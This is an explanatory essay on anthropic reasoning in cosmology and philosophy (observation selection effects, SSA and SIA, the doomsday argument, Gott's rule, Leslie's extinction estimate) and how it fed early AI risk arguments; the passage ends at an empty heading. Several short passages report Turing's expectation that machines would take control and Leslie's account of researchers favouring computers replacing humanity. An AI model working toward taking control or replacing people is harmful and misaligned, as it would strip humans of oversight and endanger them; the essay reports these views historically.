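# How anthropic reasoning from philosophy and cosmology shaped early AI risk arguments

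## What anthropic reasoning is and how it began in cosmology

Anthropic reasoning is inference that takes into account that observers can gather evidence only where and when they exist. Physicists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to address puzzles about the age of the universe and the strength of gravity. Philosophers and futurists later applied it to the future of humanity, and it became part of the early case that technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), might end the human species. "Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being and does not refer here to the AI company of that name. Writers on AI risk have often failed to distinguish three questions: whether such an argument is sound, whether anyone used it to support a claim about AI, and whether it only drew people to the subject.

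### Observation selection effects

Drivers on a crowded motorway often feel that the next lane is moving faster than their own. Redelmeier and Tibshirani, in a paper in *Nature*, attributed this feeling to an illusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* (2000) that the drivers are right. Cars in a slow lane are closer together, so at any moment more drivers are in slow lanes than in fast ones, and a driver picked at random is probably next to faster traffic.

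The Oxford researcher Sandberg applies the same arithmetic to shop queues in *Observer selection effects*. Suppose one of two queues takes twice as long as the other, and you choose between them at random on every visit. You will join the slow queue half the time but spend two thirds of your total waiting time in it. If you judge your luck by how often you are standing in a slow queue, you will think you choose badly.

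Anthropic reasoning concerns observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because someone had to be there to observe it. Most selection biases come from the instrument, as when a net with a wide mesh lets small fish through, but these come from the observer's own existence. Everyone who has looked at the sky did so from a planet that can support life, so the fact that Earth supports life is poor evidence that planets in general do.

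### Carter's principle

People occasionally used this idea before it had a name. Bettini's *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* reports that in 1879 the English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston suggested that our part of the universe might be unusually hot because living beings must find themselves in a part fit for life. The name came from the Cambridge astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who spoke in Cracow in 1973 at a symposium for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. The printed version, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), describes the talk as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". Copernicus had taught astronomers not to assume that we are at the centre of the universe, and Carter complained that many of them had stretched this into a dogma that our position cannot be special in any way.

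His main example was a numerical coincidence. In units that set the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and Planck's constant equal to one, the age of the universe is about 10⁶⁰ and the proton's mass, m, is roughly 10⁻¹⁹. The age is then within a few powers of ten of 1/m³, though nothing in standard physics links the two numbers. Because the universe ages while the proton's mass stays constant, they can agree only during one period of cosmic history. The physicist Paul Dirac concluded in 1937 that the agreement must be permanent, and that gravity therefore weakens as the universe ages.

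Robert Dicke gave a plainer explanation in 1961. Bodies like ours need elements heavier than helium, which form inside stars, so some stars must already have burned out. We also need a steady source of energy, so other stars must still be burning. Physicists can therefore exist only when the universe is about as old as an ordinary star's lifetime, which is about 1/m³ according to the theory of stars, so any physicist who looked for the coincidence would find it. In his 2004 talk *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter said that later work had settled the matter "rather conclusively" in Dicke's favor.

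Carter generalised Dicke's argument into what he called the weak anthropic principle, that our location in space and time is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence". He also proposed a strong principle, that the universe itself, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to exist at some stage. The "must" is a deduction from our existence and implies no purpose. For instance, if the force that binds atomic nuclei were rather weaker, hydrogen would be the only element and we could not exist, so we can infer that the force is not that weak.

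This kind of inference does not explain why the force has its particular strength. For an explanation, Carter wrote, one could "as a last resort" imagine a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with every combination of constants, only a few of which contain anyone to measure them. He admitted he would prefer a deeper theory from which the constants followed. Nine years later his doubts had grown, and in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) he declined to defend the strong principle with the conviction he felt the weak one deserved. He also regretted the word "anthropic", because the same reasoning would apply to any extraterrestrial civilisation, and thought "self-selection principle" might have been better.

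### Why some physicists welcomed it and others did not

The idea had prominent supporters from the start. John Wheeler had pressed Carter to put it on record, and Stephen Hawking and Barry Collins had already used it in 1973 to explain why the universe looks the same in all directions. Most physicists nonetheless regarded it as a philosophical oddity, according to the cosmologist Ellis (2011) in *Editorial note to “Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology”*. A 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler made the subject widely known but also did it some harm by adding a "final" principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing never dies out once it has arisen. The critic Martin Gardner renamed this the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle.

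Ellis thinks minds changed largely because of the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Weinberg (2005) wrote in *Living in the Multiverse* that well-understood quantum effects would by themselves make this energy some 10⁵⁶ times larger than observation allows, and that nobody could find a mechanism that cancels the excess. In 1987 he had pointed out that if the value varies from one universe to another, observers will find themselves only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. He and two colleagues then calculated what typical observers should expect to see. They concluded that a vacuum energy much below 0.6 of the critical density (the density that separates eventual collapse from endless expansion in a universe without such energy) would be too small for anthropic reasoning to explain. Observations of distant supernovae soon gave a value of about 0.7.

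Weinberg's work on the cosmological constant is the best case anyone has made for the strong principle as a working tool, but only a moderate one. He calculated that a random observer would see a value as low as ours with a probability of 15.6 per cent, or 7.2 per cent under a different assumption about how matter must clump to retain heavy elements. The editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to publishing any anthropic calculations, but accepted the paper after Weinberg and his colleagues pointed out that their calculation could have counted against the anthropic explanation.

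The two camps disagree about testability. Smolin argues in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that if there is a vast ensemble of universes with randomly varying constants, some universe in it has whatever properties we measure, so no measurement could contradict the theory. He adds that statistical predictions don't make the theory testable either, because our universe is already rare under the theory. He also thinks Weinberg's result requires only the observation that galaxies exist, not any premise about life or other universes. Livio and Rees (2018) argue in *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse* that investigating whether a multiverse exists is genuine science, even if some features of our world turn out to have no other explanation.

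Smolin does not object to Dicke's argument, which rests on known facts about stars in the one universe we can see. The later arguments about human survival also mostly concern our place in this universe, so the complaint about unobservable worlds largely does not apply to them. Their weakness is that they need a further assumption. Dicke needed only the premise that observers cannot exist where conditions forbid them, but a forecast based on our existence also requires a rule for how probable it is that we should be these observers and not others.

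### Bayes' rule

Such rules work through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

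The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability, P(H | E) the posterior, and P(E | H) the likelihood. To compare two hypotheses, one multiplies the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Carter illustrated the effect of selection with a barn where grain is disappearing and mice and rats are equally plausible culprits. You set a trap and catch a mouse. If the first catch had, say, a 90 per cent chance of being a mouse if mice were to blame and a 10 per cent chance if rats were, the odds are now nine to one in favour of mice. But if the trap is too small for a rat, the first catch would be a mouse on either theory, unless mice are very rare. The likelihoods are then equal, and the odds stay even. Similarly, the existence of life on Earth does not show that life is common, because the first inhabited planet anyone examines is always their own.

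### The reference class, SSA and SIA

In the barn we know what the trap can catch, but it is much less clear what likelihood to assign when the evidence is "I exist, here and now". In 2004 Carter proposed spreading the prior probability of our own situation evenly over all observers "sufficiently comparable with ourselves". Bostrom had by then given a rule of this kind its usual name, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a set called your reference class. The main rival is the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

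A thought experiment shows the difference. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever exist. If it lands heads, there is one person, in room 1, and if it lands tails, there are 100, in rooms 1 to 100. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, but you cannot yet see the number on the door. How probable is heads?

With SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2. The coin was fair and someone was going to wake up either way, so waking up is no evidence of how it landed. With SIA, you weight each outcome by its population, so the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 100 and the probability of heads is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

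Now you look at the door and see the number 1. You were certain to see it if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing it if the coin landed tails. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of heads by 100, whichever assumption you began with.

| | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after seeing room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

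So a follower of SSA becomes almost certain that few people exist, while a follower of SIA returns to even odds. The SSA row becomes the doomsday argument if we replace room numbers with birth ranks (people's positions in the order in which all humans are born) and the coin with a short or a long human future.

Neither assumption is clearly better. A frequency count supports SIA. If the experiment is run a thousand times, with 500 heads and 500 tails, 50,500 people wake up, and only 500 of them live in a heads world. Bostrom objected that SIA would let someone settle by reasoning alone whether the universe is finite or infinite, since an infinite universe has more observers. The essay *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* describes the lack of a good philosophical justification as the biggest problem with SIA.

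SSA's answer depends on the reference class, the set of beings counted as observers, which is a problem because nobody has found an agreed way to choose it. Suppose that on heads the other 99 rooms hold chimpanzees. If chimpanzees do not count, SSA still gives heads a probability of 1/2 when you wake up human. If they do count, you had a 1 in 100 chance of being the human on heads and were certain to be human on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/101. SIA gives 1/101 in both cases, because the extra weight it gives to a world with more observers exactly cancels the smaller chance of being a particular one of them. Smolin similarly argues that in cosmology, reasonable changes to the group in which we suppose ourselves typical can turn an argument for a true conclusion into one for a false conclusion.

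### Warnings about machines before the anthropic arguments

People worried about intelligent machines long before anthropic reasoning entered the discussion. In a 1951 lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could design machines better than itself. He predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell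 them how to keep it under control. Good still thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

All three reasoned from what machines might be able to do. In these texts, none of them estimated the probability of human extinction or drew conclusions from their own position as observers, although Good was a committed Bayesian and knew the necessary mathematics. Anthropic arguments later added a reason, independent of any particular machine or weapon, to expect a short human future.

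A hint of that appeared in print in 1983. After Carter presented his paper on evolution at the Royal Society, the astronomer William McCrea asked about the role catastrophes seemed to play in it. Carter answered that he preferred the word "cut-off" for natural limits such as the death of the Sun. He said "catastrophe" would better suit a man-made ecological disaster, which one might well discuss with reference to the anthropic principle.

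## The doomsday argument and the objections to it

The doomsday argument treats our birth rank, meaning our place in the order of all human births, as evidence about how long humanity will last. Because we come early in that order, the argument goes, a short human future is more probable than we would otherwise think. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works.

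### From urns to people

Bostrom introduces the statistics with two urns in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. One urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw one ball at random, and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. The small urn is therefore 100,000 times as likely as the large one, and you should be 99.999 per cent sure that you have it.

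Now replace the balls with people. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank is about 100 billion. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only two totals are possible: either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. From ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on, you give the smaller total a prior probability of 5 per cent. Under SSA, the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, which is a thousand times smaller. Bayes' rule gives:

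P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) ÷ (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) = 1,000/1,019 ≈ 98%

The exact rank makes no difference as long as both totals allow it. Bostrom puts it at 60 billion and gets the same answer.

Under SIA, your existence favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand before you consider your rank, because that total includes a thousand times as many people. Your rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the probability returns to 5 per cent.

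| | Odds of 200 billion to 200 trillion under SSA | Odds under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary evidence | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| After taking account of your existence | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19,000 |
| After taking account of your birth rank | 1,000 to 19 (98%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |

Even under SSA, the argument only raises the probability of the smaller total. Someone who initially gave that total a one-in-a-million chance would raise it to about one in a thousand, and could still expect humanity to have a long future. The philosopher John Leslie stressed this point.

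### Where the argument came from, and Gott's rule

Several people found the argument independently. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, first set it out in print in 1989, in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society. The Danish physicist Holger Bech Nielsen also had a version, which Bostrom dates to 1981, though later authors usually cite his 1989 paper.

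The version that reached the most scientists came from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in *Nature*, started from a single assumption: if nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of it, with at least one fortieth of the lifetime behind you and at least one fortieth still ahead. If exactly one fortieth has passed, the remaining thirty-nine fortieths are 39 times as long as the past. If thirty-nine fortieths have passed, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So with 95 per cent confidence:

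past / 39 < future < 39 × past

The same reasoning gives a 50 per cent chance that something will last for another one third to three times its current age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The 50 per cent rule would have given it another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down after 20. For a species about 200,000 years old, the 95 per cent rule gives a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years. Gott also concluded that we are unlikely to colonise the galaxy, because nearly all humans would then live after colonisation, making us extraordinarily early.

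Gott later tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. In *Space Longevity*, he reported that the 95 per cent rule had been right for 94.55 per cent of them, with one case still open. This is good evidence that the rule has the right success rate over many cases when the forecaster uses only age, but not that anyone should rely on it when they know more. Bostrom imagines a member of a terrorist group that has planned in detail how to destroy Stonehenge and has already loaded the explosives into a truck. That person would be foolish to predict the monument's future from how long it has stood. We also know a good deal about threats to humanity, so Bostrom rejects Gott's version of the doomsday argument outright.

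The Carter-Leslie version avoids this mistake because it starts with a prior and updates it on birth rank. But it can lead to the same forecast as Gott's rule. Suppose your prior for a total of N people is proportional to 1/N, which makes each doubling of the total as probable as the last. Applying SSA multiplies this by another 1/N, and the probability that the total will exceed 40 times the births so far is then exactly 1/40, as in Gott's rule. Someone who has almost no idea how many people there will be would therefore reach Gott's forecast by the Carter-Leslie method.

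### SIA and the presumptuous philosopher

The most common way to resist the argument is to accept SIA. The Dutch philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks made the first objection of this type in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, then proved that SIA cancels the argument exactly. Carter, Leslie and Gott sent them long replies, and neither side persuaded the other. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reached the same result in 1999 by imagining disembodied souls waiting for bodies. Your soul would be more likely to get one in a world with more bodies. Ken Olum defended SIA at length in 2002.

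Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, answers with a story set in 2100. Physicists have two candidates left for a final theory, and the evidence supports them equally. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more probable. Bostrom finds this "presumptuous philosopher" absurd and concludes that SIA is false. Birth rank cannot cancel SIA's boost to the second theory here, because if there are other civilisations we don't know our rank among all observers in the universe.

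Olum accepted the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the same side in *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021). They can point out that rejecting SIA leads to conclusions at least as strange. Bostrom himself supplied one of the best examples. Adam and Eve, the only people alive, know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which SSA makes extremely improbable, so Adam should expect a deer.

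Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept results of this kind. In one case without the biblical setting, a random number generator picks a number from 1 to 50, and a bomb will destroy the world if the number is 47. Humanity faces few other threats, so if any other number comes up, the total number of people who ever live will probably be enormous. A believer in the doomsday argument should expect 47, although its chance is only 1 in 50. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a similar case in which survival depends on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd, and we seem able to infer which from our birth rank.

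Bostrom argued in defence that probabilistic reasoning always misleads a few people in unusual positions, and that Adam's position is very unusual. Adelstein replies that it is unreasonable for Adam to expect the deer in the first place, and that Bostrom's defence doesn't address this complaint. Adelstein seems right. The bomb case is especially hard to accept, because everyone knows the generator's true odds and nothing about the device has changed. But the presumptuous philosopher also claims to know something about physics without looking, so each side must accept at least one conclusion that most people would reject. As things stand, the doomsday argument cannot persuade anyone who prefers SIA's strange results to SSA's.

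The argument can also fail under SSA if there are other intelligent species. Suppose we knew that a million species will have 200 billion members each and another million will have 200 trillion each, but not which kind we are. A random observer is a thousand times more likely to belong to any particular large species than to any particular small one, so finding that you are human favours a large humanity by a factor of a thousand. Finding that you are among the first 200 billion humans cancels this, and the probability that humanity is small returns to its original 5 per cent. Bostrom accepts this result. If we do not know what proportion of species are short-lived, our early position is evidence that short-lived species are common, which indirectly raises our own risk. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) similarly found that in an infinite universe the argument applies only to things that change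 the average lifetime of all civilisations, and not to dangers peculiar to ours.

### Who counts

The doomsday argument's conclusion depends on which reference class you use. Leslie thought this did little harm. He thought you could choose the class to suit your question, just as you can ask how many red balls an urn contains or how many pink ones. You could count only two-armed humans with minds like ours, or also include descendants with "godlike intelligence".

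Bostrom illustrates the consequences with the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born. You are at the start of that class, so by the doomsday argument you should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, replied that this result is harmless because the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is tiny. But this reply does not work in every case. Suppose you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. You can run the argument with all humans as the class, or with only those who know about Crick and Watson. The two calculations start from the same prior but give different probabilities for the same event, and Leslie's account gives no way to choose between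 them.

This seems to be the most damaging objection for anyone who wants a number from the argument. It leaves the size of the shift up to whoever does the calculation, though it does not rule out a shift.

### Random sampling without a lottery

William Eckhardt, a commodities trader who wrote on the argument in philosophy journals in the 1990s, thought the urn analogy failed because someone draws the ball from the urn, but nobody drew us. Franceschi's *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2009) treats his analysis as the main rival to Carter and Leslie's. Eckhardt replaces the urn with a machine that issues numbered tokens in order. If you watch token 7 come out, you learn nothing about whether the machine will stop at 50 or at 100, because it would have issued token 7 at that moment in either case. Human births also happen in order, and the hundred-billionth person would have been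 born whether or not trillions more followed.

Korb and Oliver made a similar point about genes: your DNA could not have appeared before your ancestors' DNA, so your place in history was never random. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), answers with an example of Leslie's. An experimenter plans to raise three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another century. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which sex the large batch is. You should bet that it is female. If everyone bets that the large batch is their own sex, five thousand win and three lose, even though each person's genes fixed their sex. On Bostrom's account, SSA only specifies how confident you should be in one thing given another, and does not describe a physical lottery.

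Leslie's example shows that you can reason as if you were a random sample even without a lottery. It does not settle the doomsday case, though, because exactly 5,003 people exist in the example whichever sex is in the large batch. In the doomsday argument the number of people is in dispute, and Bostrom elsewhere identifies this as the feature all the paradoxical cases share. We know the chances of drawing a particular ball because we can easily imagine having drawn one without yet looking at its number. To defend the doomsday argument in the same way, we would have to imagine knowing everything relevant about the risks to humanity but having no idea of our own birth rank, and Bostrom concedes that he could not find a satisfactory description of such a state.

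In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2003) argued that any assumption about how we came to make our observations is an empirical claim with testable consequences, and that both Gott's and Leslie's assumptions fail such tests. This objection is stronger against Gott, whose rule makes a claim about when observations happen. A follower of Leslie can reply, as Bostrom does, that SSA describes no process and so has none to test. That reply protects the argument from empirical refutation, but it also means that data cannot support SSA.

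### Korb and Oliver

The objection about genes was one of five that Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1998. They also imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 births, in which each member predicts that the total will be no more than twice their own birth rank. Of these predictions, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which they considered little better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that they had picked the boldest prediction a believer would bet on at even odds, so it should be right only slightly more than half the time. Members who predict a total of no more than three times their rank are right about two thirds of the time.

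Another of their objections was that the argument's reasoning also leads to absurd conclusions. By the same reasoning, if you number the minutes since you first heard of the argument, you are now at the start of the series and should expect to die before you finish reading. Bostrom answers that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is so small that it stays small even after a large shift. He adds that we know roughly how long other people live, so the case resembles the one with the known mixture of alien species, where the shift disappears.

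Korb and Oliver's remaining objections concern the prior. They thought a single observation could hardly outweigh it, and that one could make the expected population as large as one liked by considering more hypotheses. Bostrom replied to the first objection that, under Bayes' rule, one suitable observation can make even the least likely hypothesis almost certain. Someone who learned that their birth rank was 200 billion would at once rule out every smaller total. He answered the second by joking that nobody needed to worry during the Cuban missile crisis, since they could have made doom improbable by adding hypotheses. He also denied that Korb and Oliver's calculations show the shift to be small. In their example, every total up to 2,048 billion, counted in whole billions, is equally likely, and you are person number 60 billion. Bostrom reports that the argument cuts the expected population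 by 43 per cent, from 994 billion to 562 billion. But 994 billion is the expected number of births still to come. The expected total is 1,054 billion, so the cut is nearer 47 per cent and his reply is slightly stronger than he thought.

Korb and Oliver's objections mostly fail because they apply to Gott's version of the doomsday argument, or to a careless use of the argument, and not to the version that starts from a prior.

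### Why Bostrom did not accept the conclusion

Bostrom often defended the doomsday argument but thought it inconclusive. He gives his reasons in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, where he replaces observers with "observer-moments", or brief stretches of an observer's life. An observer then reasons as if their present observer-moment were randomly drawn from those in its reference class.

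In the example of the coin that fills one room on heads and 100 on tails, seeing that you are in room 1 raised the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101 under SSA. Bostrom points out that once you see the door, you can also no longer truthfully think "this is a moment at which I don't know my room". The later moment is therefore not simply the earlier one with a fact added, and it need not use the same reference class. If its reference class includes only moments at which people know they are in room 1, there is one such person whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If we treat our knowledge of our birth rank in the same way, the doomsday shift disappears without SIA.

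Bostrom claims only that we may choose the class this way, not that we must. He argues that it has to include more than the moments with exactly your evidence. Otherwise science would be impossible in a very large universe, because a few deluded observers somewhere will see any given result, and so no measurement could favour one theory over another. He suspects that the final choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

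This escape has a drawback. In the example, you are 50 per cent confident in heads before you look at the door. You have a 50.5 per cent chance of finding number 1, after which you would still give heads 1/2, and any other number would prove tails. Your average confidence in heads after looking is therefore about 25 per cent. Bostrom would reply that you have different information about yourself before and after looking. Still, it is uncomfortable to hold a belief that you expect to weaken merely because you are about to learn something.

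### A defence from 2026

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject SIA and defend a modest version of the argument. Their method, "full indexical conditioning", uses everything a reasoner knows. They call her Alice. The likelihood of her evidence is the probability that someone with all her characteristics exists, multiplied by the probability that she would be the one selected from everyone who exists. Her birth rank, k, is one of those characteristics, so only one position in history could be hers. If ε is the tiny chance that the person in that position matches her in every other way, and N is the total number of people, then:

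likelihood = ε × 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

The extra factor of N that SIA would add never appears, because Alice cannot occupy any other position. On this point, Brewer and colleagues differ from the statistician Radford Neal, whose 2006 method also uses all of a reasoner's evidence but leaves out the selection step and so removes the 1/N. They think Neal's method favours crowded universes for no good reason, much as the presumptuous philosopher does.

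Brewer and colleagues describe the 1/N factor as a mild penalty on very large populations, but its size depends on the populations compared. It favours 200 billion people over 200 trillion by a factor of a thousand. They also accept some odd consequences. For instance, the last survivor of a catastrophe would have some reason to think that few people had ever lived, though her knowledge of history would overwhelm it. The astronomer Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, rejects this whole style of reasoning because a penalty on the number of observers leads towards solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Brewer and colleagues agree that solipsism would fit such evidence best, but regard the evidence as weak.

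Their boldest claim is that the reference class problem is only apparent. They argue that if we describe populations by proportions instead of absolute numbers, a larger class only adds another unknown proportion and leaves the substantive conclusions unchanged. This holds in their example of countries, but not obviously for doomsday. Suppose the class also includes a known number, M, of other beings. The factor becomes 1/(N + M), and if M is a million trillion, it favours the smaller human total over the larger by only about 0.02 per cent, instead of a thousandfold. They leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work, and Bostrom's objection stands until there is one.

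### What the argument could show about AI

Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only how many observers of our kind there will be, not what will bring their number to an end. If the 5 per cent prior for a total of 200 billion consists of 2 percentage points for nuclear war, 2 for engineered disease and 1 for AI, the argument multiplies the odds of all three by the same factor of a thousand, which gives about 39, 39 and 20 per cent. AI's share of the danger remains one fifth, so any reason to worry more about AI than about disease has to come from evidence about AI and disease.

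A small total also does not have to mean an early catastrophe. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the 100 billion births left under the smaller total would take more than six centuries. If the population shrank, they could take far longer. Bostrom adds that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong to our reference class, in which case the argument implies only that the change will come before many more humans have lived. That is consistent with an AI killing everyone or with an AI helping people turn themselves into something else.

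Whether machine minds belong to our reference class matters for the same reason. Leslie thought there was little chance of moving human thought into machines that people would call human within the next few centuries. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If such machines belong to our reference class, the doomsday argument makes a future in which AI replaces humanity and creates trillions of minds less probable, because those minds count toward the total.

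## John Leslie's extinction estimate and its use in warnings about technology

The doomsday argument can only revise an existing estimate of the risk to humanity, so getting a number from it requires a starting estimate from another source. John Leslie published such a number in 1996, and other writers repeated it for years, often without mentioning its time span or its connection to the doomsday argument.

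### From 5 per cent to 40 per cent

In *The end is nigh*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent after considering the doomsday argument. He based the first figure, which he called a "guesstimate", on a survey of dangers, including nuclear and biological weapons, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and new diseases. He also included the possibility that a future particle accelerator might set off a change in empty space that would destroy the galaxy.

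Turning Leslie's percentages into odds shows how much weight he gave the argument. Five per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3, so the odds rose by a factor of (2/3) ÷ (1/19), or about 13. This is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The table compares it with the 30 per cent that Leslie gave in his book *The End of the World*, published a month after the article. It also includes the simple version of the argument, in which the total number of people is either 200 billion or 200 trillion.

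| | Probability of extinction | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doomsday argument | 5% | 1 to 19 | |
| Leslie's book | 30% | 3 to 7 | about 8 |
| Leslie's article | 40% | 2 to 3 | about 13 |
| Simple version | 98% | 1,000 to 19 | 1,000 |

The article's own figures would support a much larger shift. Leslie pointed out that about one in ten of all humans born so far were still alive. If humanity survived for many more centuries, or colonised the galaxy, the people alive in 1996 might be one in 10,000 of all humans, or fewer than one in ten million. One in ten is a thousand times as large as one in 10,000, and a million times as large as one in ten million.

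In his review of the book, *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, the philosopher Quentin Smith (1998) writes that Leslie told him he kept his estimate down to 30 per cent because the universe might well be indeterministic to a significant extent. In an indeterministic universe, the present does not fully fix the future. An urn already contains a definite number of balls when someone draws from it, but if the length of human history depends on chance events that have not happened yet, there may be no definite total of humans from which we could be a sample.

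A rough calculation shows how this could produce numbers like Leslie's. Suppose the argument applies with its full factor of 1,000 if the total is already settled, and has no force otherwise. Someone who gives a 38 per cent chance to the total being settled would then estimate the risk at:

0.38 × 98% + 0.62 × 5% ≈ 40%

With a 27 per cent chance, the answer is 30 per cent. So a modest change of opinion about determinism, which nobody knows how to measure, changes the estimated risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

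This concession spares Leslie some of the strange results of SSA. He need not expect a random number generator to pick the one number that destroys the world, as long as the generator is truly random and has not yet run. But it is not obvious that timing should matter so much. Someone betting on a coin toss they cannot see is as uncertain about the result if the toss happened yesterday as if it will happen tomorrow. Leslie later gave indeterminism more weight. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he accepted that in a non-deterministic world the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion at all.

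### Whether the 30 per cent includes the doomsday argument

In the book, Leslie gave his estimate as a chance of survival, which he called "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, quoted this line in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). He complained that after long discussions of separate dangers, Leslie had declined to combine their probabilities mathematically and simply reported what he felt inclined to say. Bracewell noted that actuaries have standard methods for combining several risks of death.

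Later writers turned the 70 per cent chance of survival into a 30 per cent risk of extinction, and they disagree about what it includes. The best evidence is what Leslie told Smith, that his estimate was 5 per cent before the doomsday argument and 30 per cent after it. The 5 per cent matches the starting point in his article. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, likewise describes the 30 per cent as "partly based" on the argument. So only 5 of the 30 percentage points come from Leslie's survey of dangers, and the rest come from the doomsday argument.

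If the risk is constant, a 30 per cent chance of extinction over five centuries is about 7 per cent per century, and a 5 per cent chance is about 1 per cent per century.

### What Leslie said about computers

Leslie's survey of dangers included AI. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were probably two or three centuries away, and that full-sized computers posed "the main threat in the near future". He was comparing computers with nanomachines, and did not rank them above nuclear war. Computers already helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically.

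Leslie also noted that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several had suggested that it might then be good if computers replaced all of us, since they could be happier, longer-lived and more intelligent. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that computers might soon be working towards it too.

Leslie thought bad philosophy might be partly to blame. He considered it "far from clear" that computers, however intelligent, would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living. If they were not conscious, replacing humanity with them would leave nobody to enjoy the result. He also worried about philosophers who taught that the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy.

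Leslie's concerns about AI came from what researchers said and what computers already did, not from anthropic reasoning, and they contributed to his original estimate of 5 per cent. He then used the doomsday argument to raise his estimate of the total risk, without increasing AI's share of it.

### How reviewers received the book

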